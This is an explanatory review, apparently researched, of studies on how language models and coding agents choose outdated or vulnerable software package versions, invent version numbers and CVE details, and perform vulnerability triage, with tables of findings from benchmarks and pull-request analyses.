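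Each model answered every question under two sets of instructions. Inline mode required the version in a comment beside each import, and explicit mode required a requirements.txt file along with the code. The researchers' program then extracted the versions, checked that each one existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and looked up its CVEs in OSV. The program used both sources as they stood in February 2026, so it checked every model's versions against the same list of known flaws.

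How often a model wrote versions depended heavily on the mode. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95.18% of its library uses in inline mode but only 6.45% in explicit mode. Across the ten models, the rate ranged from 26.83% to 95.18% in inline mode and from 6.45% to 59.19% in explicit mode. A model's tendency to name old versions matters only when it pins a version, because the installer normally fetches the newest compatible release of any package that requirements.txt lists without one. Many teams still want pins, because without them a project may get a different release each time someone installs it.

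### What the models wrote

The lag of 9 to 31 months behind the models' cutoffs is for the median version that each model wrote in inline mode. The study gives the dates for five models:

| Model | Listed cutoff | Median release date of versions | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.5 | April 2024 (model's own answer) | July 2023 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | About April 2024 | 16 |
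| Qwen3-30B | December 2024 (model's own answer) | May 2023 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024 (model's own answer) | March 2023 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026 (model's own answer) | June 2023 | 31 |

The four Kimi and Qwen models have listed cutoffs up to 21 months apart, but the median versions they name all came out within four months of each other in 2023. Most of the difference in their lag therefore comes from the cutoffs.

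Some of those cutoffs are doubtful. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team or Moonshot, the company behind Kimi. Wang and colleagues had to ask six of their ten models for their cutoffs, which is unreliable. Pęzik and colleagues found that Grok-4 gave a cutoff of November 2023, about a year too early, and that GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its accuracy dropped.

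Both ends of the range from 9 to 31 months depend on cutoffs taken from the models' own answers. Kimi-K2.5's stated cutoff was April 2024, but Pęzik and colleagues found that the knowledge of its predecessor, Kimi K2, extended to January 2025. Using that date would make Kimi-K2.5's lag 18 months. Qwen3.5-397B's stated cutoff was January 2026, one month before its release, whereas every model in the first section's table came out at least four months after its cutoff. If Qwen3.5's data ended in the middle of 2025, its lag would be about 25 months. GPT-5.4's lag of 16 months is more certain because OpenAI publishes the cutoff. An error in the cutoff would not change the main observation that a model released in February 2026 typically wrote versions from June 2023.

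The decline of Stack Overflow may help explain why so many of the medians fall in 2023. Wang and colleagues report that it received about 183,000 questions a month in 2020 and at most about 18,000 a month in 2025. Programmers who ask a chatbot instead leave no public text about the releases they are using, so newer versions may never be mentioned as often as those from 2021 or 2022.

The models also concentrated their choices on very few releases. Besides favoring requests 2.31.0, they gave version 3.14.0 in 73% of their answers for djangorestframework, an add-on to the web framework Django. They gave version 1.24.3 in 43% of their answers for the numerical library NumPy, and 4.2.0 in 43% for Django itself. A new flaw in one of these releases affects a large share of the code that all ten models write.

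Models sometimes name versions that don't exist. Out of 26,691 library uses in inline mode, 2,998 (11.23%) matched no published release. In 241 of these cases the package name was wrong, often because Python code imports a package under a different name from the one in the registry. In the other 2,757, the version number was plausible but had never been released. For example, several models wrote opencv-python 4.8.0, but the real releases have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74. The 11.23% is a share of all uses, including those where the model gave no version. Among the versions that models did write, between 9% (GPT-5.4) and 21% (Qwen3-30B) were invalid. These errors are easy to notice because the installation fails.

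Eight models also wrote a few versions released after their listed cutoffs, up to 3.75% of a model's versions. The most common was NumPy 2.2.5, from April 2025, which six models wrote. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models guessed it by continuing the pattern of earlier version numbers. That is very likely for Llama-4-Scout, which Meta released on 5 April 2025 with a published cutoff of August 2024. It is less certain for the Kimi, Qwen3 and MiniMax models among the six. They came out between July 2025 and February 2026, and their listed cutoffs come from the models' own answers. *HALLMARK* lists a cutoff of June 2025 for Qwen3-235B, in which case its training data could have included NumPy 2.2.5.

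### Vulnerabilities in the chosen versions

In inline mode, the share of tasks involving at least one version with a known CVE ranged from 36.70% for Qwen3-30B to 55.70% for Kimi-K2.5. For Kimi-K2.5, nearly 30% of those tasks had two or more vulnerable libraries. The ten most frequent vulnerable versions accounted for 26% of the 6,378 cases, and each of the top five appeared in the output of at least nine of the ten models. For 95% of the vulnerable versions, every release with the same major version number had a known CVE, so choosing a nearby release would rarely have avoided the problem.

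Between 62.75% and 74.51% of the vulnerable versions had a Critical or High rating, compared with 28.90% of all Python vulnerabilities in OSV. This difference may be less serious than it looks, because the first figure counts versions and the second counts individual flaws. A version with seven flaws is more likely to have a severe one than a single flaw is to be severe, so some of the difference would appear even if models picked old versions at random.

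Many of these versions would never have run, because they failed to install or didn't match the code. The researchers installed the packages for each task and ran a type checker, which looks for errors such as calls to functions that the installed version lacks. Depending on the model, 7.6% to 26.3% of the inline tasks passed this check and had a known CVE. Developers are most likely to accept this code because it has no obvious errors. GPT-5.4 had the highest share because its code passed the check most often.

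The installation failures are further evidence that the chosen versions are old. Many older packages need distutils, a module that Python 3.12 removed. On a second set of programming tasks, 90.77% of the code that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote in inline mode passed the check under Python 3.10, but 34.19% passed under Python 3.12, which came out in October 2023.

Between 72.27% and 91.37% of the distinct CVEs in the versions each model named were public before its cutoff, and the share across all the models was 81.8%. A few dated back to 2007 and 2008. If a model knew and applied everything public up to its cutoff, the versions it named would contain only CVEs disclosed later. Those made up less than a fifth of the CVEs in this test, so expired knowledge explains only a small part of the problem.

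The uncertain cutoffs don't overturn this result. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest share, 72.27%, and Google publishes its cutoff. If a model gave too early a date, as Kimi-K2.5 probably did, correcting it would move more CVEs to before the cutoff. Qwen3.5 probably gave too late a date, which would make its 91.37% too high.

### Versions that the models did not write

A more serious problem is that the exposure rates include versions the models did not choose. When a model named a library without a version, the researchers' program filled in the latest release as of February 2026. The paper's definitions count either "the explicitly specified version or the latest-release fallback", so if that latest release had a CVE, the task counted as exposed.

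The effect is clearest in explicit mode. GPT-5.4 used libraries 2,728 times and wrote a version for 6.45% of those uses, or about 176. Yet the study counts 427 vulnerable versions for GPT-5.4 in this mode, spread over 281 tasks. Even if all 176 of the model's own versions were vulnerable, the program must have supplied at least 251 of the 427. At least 105 of the 281 tasks (281 − 176) must have counted as exposed only because of versions the program filled in.

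This probably explains why Django 6.0.1 is the most frequent vulnerable version in the inline results, with 400 cases across all ten models. Django 6.0.1 came out in January 2026, after GPT-5.4's cutoff, and according to the study, GPT-5.4 wrote no versions released after its cutoff. The program must therefore have added the version number where GPT-5.4 wrote only "django". Flask 3.1.2, another recent release in the top five, may be there for the same reason.

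Without these additions, the inline rates would fall more for some models than for others. GPT-5.4 left out the version in 4.82% of its 2,387 library uses, or about 115. Even if each of those had exposed a different task, 347 of its 462 exposed tasks would remain, so the versions it named exposed at least 34.7% of all tasks. Llama-4-Scout left out the version 42% of the time, so its reported rate of 51.70% is a much less reliable measure of the risk from the versions it named.

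Removing the filled-in versions could well raise the share of CVEs disclosed before the cutoff. Maintainers usually fix known flaws before they publish a release, so most CVEs in a January 2026 release will have been disclosed after it, and therefore after the cutoff of nearly every model.

The choice of tasks also affects the rates. Every task involves a library with at least one recorded vulnerability, which makes exposure more likely than in Python projects generally. Three quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022, and a question that quotes code from 2020 may prompt a model to suggest versions from around then. The researchers took one answer per model, task and mode, and they make no claims about agents, which can run an installer, read the error and try again. A version with a CVE also isn't necessarily exploitable in a particular program. The evidence for a general preference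 for old releases is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular exposure rate.

### How much the cutoff matters

PinTrace records what models write but can't show why. Cipollone and colleagues come closer to testing the frequency explanation. They followed the functions of three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy) through 29 releases and separated those that never changed from those added, removed or altered in a release. They gave thirteen models more than 120,000 small tasks, such as filling in a missing function call or listing a function's parameters in a given release.

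The models did about equally well across old and new releases on functions that had never changed, but on functions that had changed, they did worse the newer the release was. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed this pattern even though their cutoffs fall after every release in the test. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to the smaller amount of code that had accumulated for newer releases by the time of training. They didn't count that code, so this remains an inference, but it is a good one because scores stayed flat on unchanged functions from the same releases, at the same distance from the cutoff.

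Extended reasoning did not remove the effect. On PyTorch without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.6 points lower on changed functions than on unchanged ones in the oldest release, and 11.5 points lower in the newest. With extended reasoning, the gap still grew from 4.7 points to 10.9. Telling the models which version the project used hardly helped either.

The cutoff does have an effect of its own. For models whose cutoffs fell in the middle of the release history, scores on changed functions dropped by 4.8 points across the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. *RustEvo^2* (2025), a benchmark for the Rust programming language, shows a larger difference. Without documentation, models solved 56.1% of the tasks involving changes made before their cutoffs and about 30% of those involving later changes. The two groups contained different tasks, so some of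 the difference may be due to task difficulty.

These studies concern functions, but the same reasoning applies to version numbers. The training cutoff limits which versions can appear in a model's training data, and the model tends to write the one that appears there most often.

The cutoff will also matter more as a model gets older. PinTrace tested most of its models within a few months of their release. Suppose the versions a model prefers have 100 known CVEs at that point, 82 of them from before its cutoff. If the model keeps writing the same versions and researchers find three more CVEs in them each month, there are 136 after a year and the pre-cutoff share is 60%. After two years the share is below half.

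PinTrace contains a hint that the age of a model's knowledge may affect its pre-cutoff share. Qwen3.5 has the latest listed cutoff and the highest share, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's cutoff is a year earlier and its share is the lowest. But five models with even earlier listed cutoffs have higher shares than Gemini, so other factors clearly matter too.

### Retraining and knowledge editing

Training on newer text can update a model's knowledge, but training a large model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to update existing models with less. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 114 monthly web crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024, adding one month at a time. The best method nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation.

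That method mixes older text into each update, because a model trained only on the latest month forgets much of what it learned earlier. Li and colleagues found that the older text helped models predict the documentation of NumPy, which changes slowly, but hurt them on PyTorch and Stack Overflow, which change quickly. They did not test which versions the models would write, but mixing in old web text would also bring back old version pins.

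Newly collected web text includes old text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes further training of six open models on web pages collected after their cutoffs. It notes that this data, unlike the data in most research on updating models, isn't completely new, and that anyone updating a model from the web would face the same situation. Cheng and colleagues had also found old copies of Wikipedia in recent crawls.

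A newer training cutoff can do little by itself to make a model name newer software versions. Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B about seven months after the Qwen3 models in the test, and its listed cutoff is thirteen months later, but the median version it names is only one to three months newer. GPT-5.4 did better, with a median version from about April 2024. Cipollone and colleagues also found that newer generations of models generally handle recent releases better. Training can evidently weaken the preference for old versions, but nobody outside the companies knows which changes to training did so.

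Wang and colleagues propose that a developer could search the training data for versions that are both common in the text and listed in OSV as vulnerable, then either give less weight to passages that mention those versions or attach a warning to the passages. They did not test the idea. It would address the frequency problem, but only for flaws that are public when the developer prepares the data.

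Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to correct particular facts without retraining it on everything else. Most of the relevant research deals with deprecated functions, which models used in 25% to 38% of cases across eight Python libraries, according to earlier research cited in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026). *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* proposes a lightweight form of editing to replace deprecated functions with current ones. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) takes a related approach and trains the model to avoid the old function and use its replacement.

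Some tests of these methods use made-up software updates. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* criticises an earlier benchmark for inventing updates, such as a "reverse" option for a NumPy sorting function, and describes another study that pretended Python had renamed its square-root function. A model has seldom if ever seen these functions in its training text, so teaching it one is different from overcoming a habit that thousands of real examples have reinforced.

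Editing also suits deprecated functions better than package versions. A deprecated function usually has one replacement, which stays correct for years, but the safe version of a package can change with the next advisory, as happened to React 19.1.2 after eight days. Each time, someone would have to edit the model, check that the edit had not damaged anything else and distribute the new weights. Customers who use a closed model through its maker's service can't edit the weights at all.

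*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* also describes an older method, REPLACEAPI, that does not change the model's weights. It keeps a table of deprecated functions and their replacements outside the model. When the model writes a function from the table, REPLACEAPI deletes it, inserts the replacement and lets the model continue. Developers could update a similar table of vulnerable versions on the day an advisory comes out, without retraining the model.

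## Vulnerable dependencies in agents' pull requests

PinTrace made models write version numbers from memory. An agent working in a real project can often avoid that, because the package manager (the program that downloads and installs dependencies) can pick the version, or the project may already specify one. Researchers have studied agents' pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting) to find out how often agents add vulnerable versions in practice.

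### Who chooses the version

The JavaScript package manager, npm, chooses releases in a typical way. If an agent runs "npm install sax", npm fetches the release labeled "latest" in the registry, or the newest one that works with the installed version of Node.js, the program that runs the code. If the agent runs "npm install sax@0.1.1", npm installs exactly that release, however old it is, or fails if it doesn't exist. In the opening example, an install command without a version number would have fetched a React release with React2Shell already fixed, even though GPT-5.4 had no information about the flaw.

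Many projects also have a lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package, including the dependencies of dependencies. When someone runs "npm install" without naming a package, npm keeps the lockfile's versions as long as they satisfy the ranges in the manifest. So an agent can change a range from ^7.0.0 to ^7.1.0 (the caret allows any later release of version 7) without upgrading anything, if the installed version already satisfies the new range.

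| What the agent does | What determines the version | How old knowledge can do harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes an exact version, such as requests==2.31.0 | The model | The project gets whatever version the model remembers |
| Runs an install command without a version | The package manager | It doesn't affect the version, though the model still picks the package |
| Writes an open range, such as requests>=2.31.0 | The package manager, or the lockfile if there is one | Rarely, because the range allows newer releases |
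| Writes a range with an upper limit, such as pandas<3 | The package manager, up to the limit | The limit can exclude the release with the fix |
| Installs from an existing lockfile | Whoever last updated the lockfile | The agent may see no reason to replace a vulnerable version |

The package manager can only fetch a new release if the agent can reach the registry, and companies that host agents set different defaults for this access. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex cloud has full internet access while it sets up a project, but the service turns access off before the agent starts work. Users can turn it back on for a list of sites that includes the main registries. GitHub lets its Copilot cloud agent reach the registries of popular programming languages by default, and Anthropic does the same for new Claude Code cloud environments. An agent without access has to use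 the packages installed during setup or write a version from memory without being able to check that it exists.

### What agents and people chose

In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues at Purdue University (2026) compared dependency changes made by agents and by people in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. They extracted 117,062 changes in seven package ecosystems from a public collection of pull requests. For each added or updated dependency, they searched a database for vulnerabilities in the chosen version, and counted only those disclosed before the pull request was submitted.

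| | Agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those with a patched version already available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Vulnerable versions that need a major upgrade to fix | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |
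| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net change in vulnerable dependencies | 98 more | 1,316 fewer |

Agents chose a vulnerable version about one and a half times as often as people did, though both did so rarely. The vulnerable versions that agents chose were also harder to replace, because fixing them required a major upgrade almost three times as often as fixing the ones people chose. A major upgrade changes the first part of a version number, for example from 2.4.1 to 3.0.0, to signal that existing code may stop working.

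Agents and people introduced critical vulnerabilities at similar rates, between seven and eight per thousand added or updated dependencies (290 in total for agents and 305 for people). Critical flaws made up a smaller share of agents' vulnerabilities, 12.0% against 23.3% for people, because agents introduced many more of the less severe flaws. For example, agents introduced about 17 High-severity vulnerabilities per thousand dependencies, compared with 7 for people.

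The net figures differ by 1,414, of which 1,149 is because people made more fixes. If agents had chosen vulnerable versions at the human rate, they would have introduced about 617 instead of 924. That would have given them a net reduction of 209 vulnerable dependencies, still far less than the 1,316 for people.

### How much of the difference comes from old knowledge

People and agents probably had different tasks. The average human pull request in the study contained almost ten dependency changes, and the average agent pull request fewer than two. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) classifies the agents' pull requests by purpose. About 43% added features, 24% fixed bugs and 12% changed documentation. Only 4.5% fell under "build" or "chore", the usual labels for routine dependency upgrades. Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether the two groups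 had similar tasks, and offer the human figures only as context.

People made more fixes than agents did, although updates made up only 15.8% of their changes, compared with 25.5% of the agents'. People removed dependencies more often, in about 37% of their changes compared with 29.5% for agents, and the study counts removing a vulnerable dependency as a fix. Someone who deletes an abandoned part of a project therefore gets credit for fixing every vulnerable package it used, even if they didn't know about any of the flaws.

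The study also can't show how a version got into a manifest. An agent may have written it from memory, copied it from elsewhere in the project or followed a user's instruction. Singla and colleagues did not compare the disclosure dates with the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the 924 versions could include vulnerabilities disclosed before the cutoffs as well as after them. The greater need for major upgrades suggests that agents chose older versions, as one would expect from PinTrace. But an old project may need an old version of a package, and the study did not test for that.

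Another study of the same collection, Twist and Zhang's *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), found only 2,128 new dependencies in 26,760 agent pull requests. Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000 additions, so the counts are in doubt. Twist and Zhang covered four programming languages, but these account for 80% of the agents' pull requests, so language coverage can't explain a difference this large. They also excluded lockfiles, because these contain many packages that a project doesn't use directly. If the larger count includes entries that a tool wrote automatically, agents didn't choose all 924 vulnerable versions.

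The new dependencies that Twist and Zhang found came from 345 pull requests, 1.3% of the total. A few of these created whole projects and added many packages at once, so the choices were not independent. The agents gave a version or range for 75% of the new dependencies, including all of those in TypeScript and Go but only 47% of those in C#. Many of the additions were testing and development tools, where a vulnerability often matters less because users of the finished program never run these tools.

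All these results describe agents that are now quite old. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the agents submitted their pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025, and OpenAI's Codex wrote about 65% of them. Every model in the first section's table came out after that period.

Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, that would give every agent the same tasks. Each task would start from a fixed copy of a project and have a reference date for deciding which vulnerabilities were public. Depending on the task, the agent should reuse a package the project already has, add a suitable one, avoid adding an unnecessary one or choose a safe version. In one example, the agent has to fix date parsing without adding a dependency, which it can do with a library already in the project. The benchmark would also run tasks with and without an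 explicit dependency policy, to distinguish following instructions from exercising judgement.

So far the paper contains only a design and no results. The design includes giving agents different tools for the same tasks, which would help measure the effect of outdated knowledge. If an agent chose vulnerable versions without registry access and safe ones with it, the task could not explain the difference. Testing for post-cutoff vulnerabilities would also require a reference date later than the model's cutoff.

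### Upgrade advice from memory

The software company Sonatype tested models without tools for *From Guesswork to Grounded*. It gave GPT-5 the names and current versions of packages from real business applications and asked which version to move to. Of the model's 36,870 recommendations, 27.76% named versions that don't exist. The error rate was 1.69% when the model expressed high confidence and 47.38% when it expressed low confidence, but it expressed high confidence in fewer than 4% of cases.

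Real versions with new problems are more dangerous than invented ones, because invented versions fail to install. GPT-5's advice made 345 components less secure. For example, it recommended color 5.0.1, a release that attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency. The attack came after the model's training data ended, so it had probably guessed the next version number, as other models did with NumPy 2.2.5.

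Following GPT-5's advice still improved the applications' average security score by 120%. Upgrading every package to its latest release, which requires no judgement by a model, improved it by 267%. Sonatype estimates that these upgrades would take 314 hours of developers' time per application, because major upgrades often break existing code. Both the score and the time estimate are Sonatype's own.

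Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* repeated the test with seven models released between February 2025 and February 2026. About 6% of the versions recommended by the best of them did not exist, down from around a quarter for the older models. But the newest models also advised no change for about a third of the packages, compared with roughly 17% for the older ones, so part of the improvement came from recommending fewer changes.

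Advising no change was usually reasonable, since 93% to 95% of the packages that received this advice had no known vulnerability. In the remaining cases, the most cautious models left 800 to 900 Critical and High vulnerabilities in place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both advised keeping the current version of 356 packages with a Critical or High vulnerability. Opus alone did so for another 247, and Gemini alone for another 180. When asked for reasons, models sometimes responded that the current version was too recent for them to tell whether a newer one existed.

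Sonatype sells the remedy it recommends, a service called Sonatype Guide that gives agents current version data. It tested the service on 397 difficult packages with GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model. Nano invented 88.9% of its versions without the service and 6.8% with it, while Claude Opus 4.6 invented 32.0% without it. But Sonatype had chosen more than half of these packages because Nano had previously invented versions for them, which inflates Nano's rate without the service. Sonatype also didn't test Opus with the service, or either model with a free lookup in a public registry, which would catch a version that doesn't exist.

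The company's totals for the remaining vulnerabilities are hard to interpret. In one passage, the newest models each leave roughly 4,100 to 4,200 Critical and High vulnerabilities after all their recommendations are applied. Another passage gives a range of 10,830 to 14,325 across all seven models for what seems to be the same measure. The rates of invented versions are more reliable, because anyone can check whether a release exists.

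### How many vulnerable versions have an easy fix

Wang and colleagues found that 95% of PinTrace's vulnerable versions had no CVE-free release in the same major series. In the Purdue study, 58% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of the people's had a fix that didn't require a major upgrade. The figures differ so much mainly because the researchers defined a fix differently.

| Source | What it examined | What counts as an easy fix | Share with an easy fix |
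| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,289 different vulnerable Python versions | A release in the same major series with no CVE in the February 2026 records | 5% |
| Singla and colleagues | 924 vulnerable choices by agents in seven ecosystems | A patched version for the known vulnerability, without a major upgrade | 58% |
| Sonatype | Critical and High vulnerabilities that remained after models' advice | An upgrade that Sonatype's data rates as safe and non-breaking | 60% to 70% |

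Suppose a project uses version 2.1 of a library, and an advisory reports a serious flaw that version 2.2 fixes. Singla and colleagues would count the move to 2.2 as a minor upgrade. A year later, researchers find a mild flaw in every release of version 2, and the maintainers fix it only in 3.0. Wang and colleagues, checking the records after that, would find no version 2 release without a known flaw, even though upgrading to 2.2 still removes the serious one.

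Another difference is that Wang and colleagues counted each combination of library and version once, however many times the models wrote it, whereas Singla and colleagues counted every choice. The 95% measures how rarely a small upgrade removes every known flaw, so it is no reason to ignore a small upgrade that fixes the flaw described in an advisory.

The Purdue percentages must include some upgrades to fixes that came out after the pull request, which an agent could not have chosen even with perfect information. The study classifies nearly all of the agents' 924 vulnerable versions by the size of the upgrade they need, but about 124 of the 924 had no patched release at the time of the pull request.

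### Agents with registry access in late 2026

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested two recent agents that could reach package registries: Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent attempted 60 tasks three times, with ten tasks for each of six ecosystems. The prompts asked for a feature without mentioning a dependency, so the agent could decide whether to use a package and which version. The researchers called a version choice stale if it excluded the package's latest release as of 2 October 2026.

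| Ecosystem | Stale choices, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale choices, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The totals leave out runs in which the agent added no dependency. They depend heavily on the choice of ecosystems. Without GitHub Actions, the rate falls to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

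Neither agent made a stale choice in Python, although PinTrace had found old Python versions in the answers of all ten of its models. The agents mostly used "uv add", a command that looks up the latest release and writes it to the manifest, and sometimes wrote an open range. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests, has no such command, so a developer or agent types the version of each reusable step into a file. Both agents did this from memory and got an old version every time, for example version 4 of a step whose latest release was 7.0.1.

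Access to a registry only helps if the agent uses it. Opus checked Maven's main registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, but DeepSeek did so in only 14, mostly for one framework. DeepSeek wrote version 5.11.4 of the testing library JUnit Jupiter in all three runs of one task, when the latest release was 6.1.3. In another run, it found the latest release of a MySQL database connector, 26.7.0, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

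Some stale choices were sensible. One task required a project that runs on Java 7, and both agents usually chose an old release of the Kotlin programming language because newer releases don't support Java 7. In GitHub Actions, a tag such as "v4" normally points to the newest release of version 4, which may include security fixes even when version 7 is out. The researchers didn't check whether the old versions had vulnerabilities, so the 29% and 39% can't be compared with the 2.46% in the Purdue study.

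The test may also understate how often a project installs an old release. Sharma and colleagues counted an open version range as current because it allows the latest version, but a lockfile may keep the project on an older one.

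## Triage, code review and cryptographic advice

A package manager can supply a current version number that the model doesn't know, but agents have no equivalent command for ranking vulnerabilities, reviewing code or recommending an encryption method. In these tasks, the harm from an old training cutoff depends on how much of the relevant information is missing from the prompt and has to come from the model's memory.

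### Triage with the advisory in the prompt

Triage means deciding which of many vulnerabilities to fix first. In *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, a workshop paper from February 2026, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues found that models did this slightly better for vulnerabilities from after their training cutoff than for earlier ones, even though they may have learned about the earlier ones in training.

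They gave 384 real vulnerabilities to three small models from 2024: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Half of the vulnerabilities came out before August 2023, within all three models' cutoffs, and half came out after 1 November 2023, beyond all of them. The models answered four questions from SSVC, the framework behind CISA's patching deadlines:

- Are attackers exploiting the vulnerability?
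- Can they automate the attack?
- How much control does a successful attack give them?
- How much would it harm the organisation's mission and people's wellbeing?

The researchers took the correct answers to the first three from CISA's published assessments. The fourth depends on the organisation, so they described an organisation with high, medium or low stakes in the prompt and used that level as the correct answer. They tried twelve ways of prompting and ran each test three times.

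The answers' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model raises false alarms or misses real cases, averaged 0.437 for post-cutoff vulnerabilities and 0.393 for pre-cutoff ones. The best combination, Gemini with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.82 and 0.77 when judging whether attackers were exploiting a vulnerability.

Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that outdated reports in the training data interfere with the models' answers. Researchers and vendors revise what they publish about a vulnerability for months, so a model may have learned several conflicting accounts of an older one. For a vulnerability it has never seen, it has only the prompt to go on. This is plausible, since training data does contain many old copies of web pages. But averaging the paper's scores by question gives a pattern that doesn't fit well:

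| Question | Mean F1, pre-cutoff | Mean F1, post-cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation | 0.294 | 0.365 |
| Automation | 0.455 | 0.493 |
| Technical impact | 0.530 | 0.607 |
| Mission and wellbeing | 0.291 | 0.282 |

Outdated reports should lower scores most on exploitation, because that answer often changes after disclosure. Technical impact changes much less, yet the difference there is just as large. Gemini's scores for mission and wellbeing are even harder to explain, because the correct answer came from the prompt, not the vulnerability's history. Gemini's mean still fell from 0.399 before the cutoff to 0.356 after it, a change about as large as the overall difference but in the opposite direction. The two sets of vulnerabilities probably differ in ways unrelated to memory.

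The overall difference could also be chance. Its p-value is 0.075, so a difference at least this large would occur about 7.5% of the time if the cutoff had no effect. The p-value is itself unreliable because the calculation treats the 144 scores on each side of the cutoff as independent. Those scores come from three models, twelve prompts and four questions applied to the same vulnerabilities, so a few easy vulnerabilities in the newer half could raise dozens of scores at once. The calculation also ignores the pairing between pre-cutoff and post-cutoff scores, which could make the result look weaker than it is.

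*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of this field, attributes the result to differences in the vulnerability records. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) gives a reason to take this explanation seriously, since it found that a model's scores change with the date of the test material on many kinds of task. For example, GPT-5.6 did worse on newer questions about scientific citations and better on newer questions about the news.

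They also trained a small model to classify the root causes of vulnerabilities in the NVD. It did 2.63 percentage points better on the following year's vulnerabilities when trained only on examples from the latest year instead of from all earlier years, so the records evidently change over time.

A more direct test of the interference explanation would compare vulnerabilities whose records changed after publication with those whose records did not. The data for this exists in *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026), which collects old and updated versions of CVE records to train models to prefer the updated ones.

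Every prompt in the study included the official description of the vulnerability, and many also included analysts' notes or a vendor advisory. With that text available, the models did at least as well on vulnerabilities they could not have learned about in training. The prompting method affected scores much more than the vulnerability's date did. On exploitation of the older vulnerabilities, GPT-4o mini scored 0.10 with a plain question and 0.59 with worked examples of reasoning. The models tested are old and cheap, and newer ones may behave differently.

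Models can misjudge a bug's severity even when they have the full report. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) gave models complete bug reports whose severity the vendors had confirmed, and found that the models' errors tended to go in particular directions. Misreading one item in a CVSS assessment can change a vulnerability's rating from High to Critical.

An advisory can also be out of date. The React team published its announcement two days before CISA added the flaw to its KEV list, so an agent working from a saved copy would have correct details about the flaw but still rank it too low. Al Haddad and colleagues included CISA's KEV entries in their prompts for the 20 of 384 vulnerabilities that had them.

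The sources sometimes disagree, too. CISA's assessment of CVE-2019-2861 gives its exploitation status as "none", but Exploit-DB, a public collection of attack code, has an entry for it. An agent that reports the public attack code would get the question about exploitation status wrong in the study, although a security team would want to know about the code.

### CVE numbers without a description

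A security tool or a colleague may give an agent only a CVE number. The number contains only a year and a serial number, so a model that doesn't look it up has to recall the details of the flaw from memory.

For *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025), Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues tested ChatGPT between April and June 2024. They gave it 100 real CVE numbers and 100 made up by a script, and asked for the affected product, severity, publication date and description. ChatGPT gave plausible answers for 97 of the made-up numbers and 96 of the real ones. When the researchers asked whether each made-up number was real, it identified none as fake.

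The answers about real vulnerabilities were nearly as bad. In 95 of 100 cases, ChatGPT's description had nothing to do with the actual advisory. Missing training data can't explain all of these errors, because the sample included old vulnerabilities, such as a 2016 flaw in Jenkins, a program that automates software builds. A model may have learned about a flaw without learning its number, since the number appears in far fewer places than the product's name. An invented description therefore doesn't indicate that a vulnerability was disclosed after the model's training cutoff.

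The test made invented answers more likely than necessary because it required the labelled fields "without other text", which left little room for a warning. Still, many automated systems require this kind of fixed format because another program has to read the result. One person judged which answers were plausible.

*SECURE* (2024), a set of security tests for language models, shows how much it helps to give a model the CVE record. It asked seven models 466 true-or-false questions about CVEs from 2024, all published after the models' training data ended. With the record in the prompt, the models answered between 64% and 88% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a version without the records, the correct response was to decline, which GPT-4 did 88% of the time and GPT-3.5 did 8% of the time.

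Both tests used models that are now at least two years old. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined the related problem of invented package names. It tested five frontier models in April 2026 and found a narrower range of error rates than in 2024, but warns that smaller and older models may still invent names as often as before. The same could be true of CVE details, and many companies use small models for routine triage because they are cheap.

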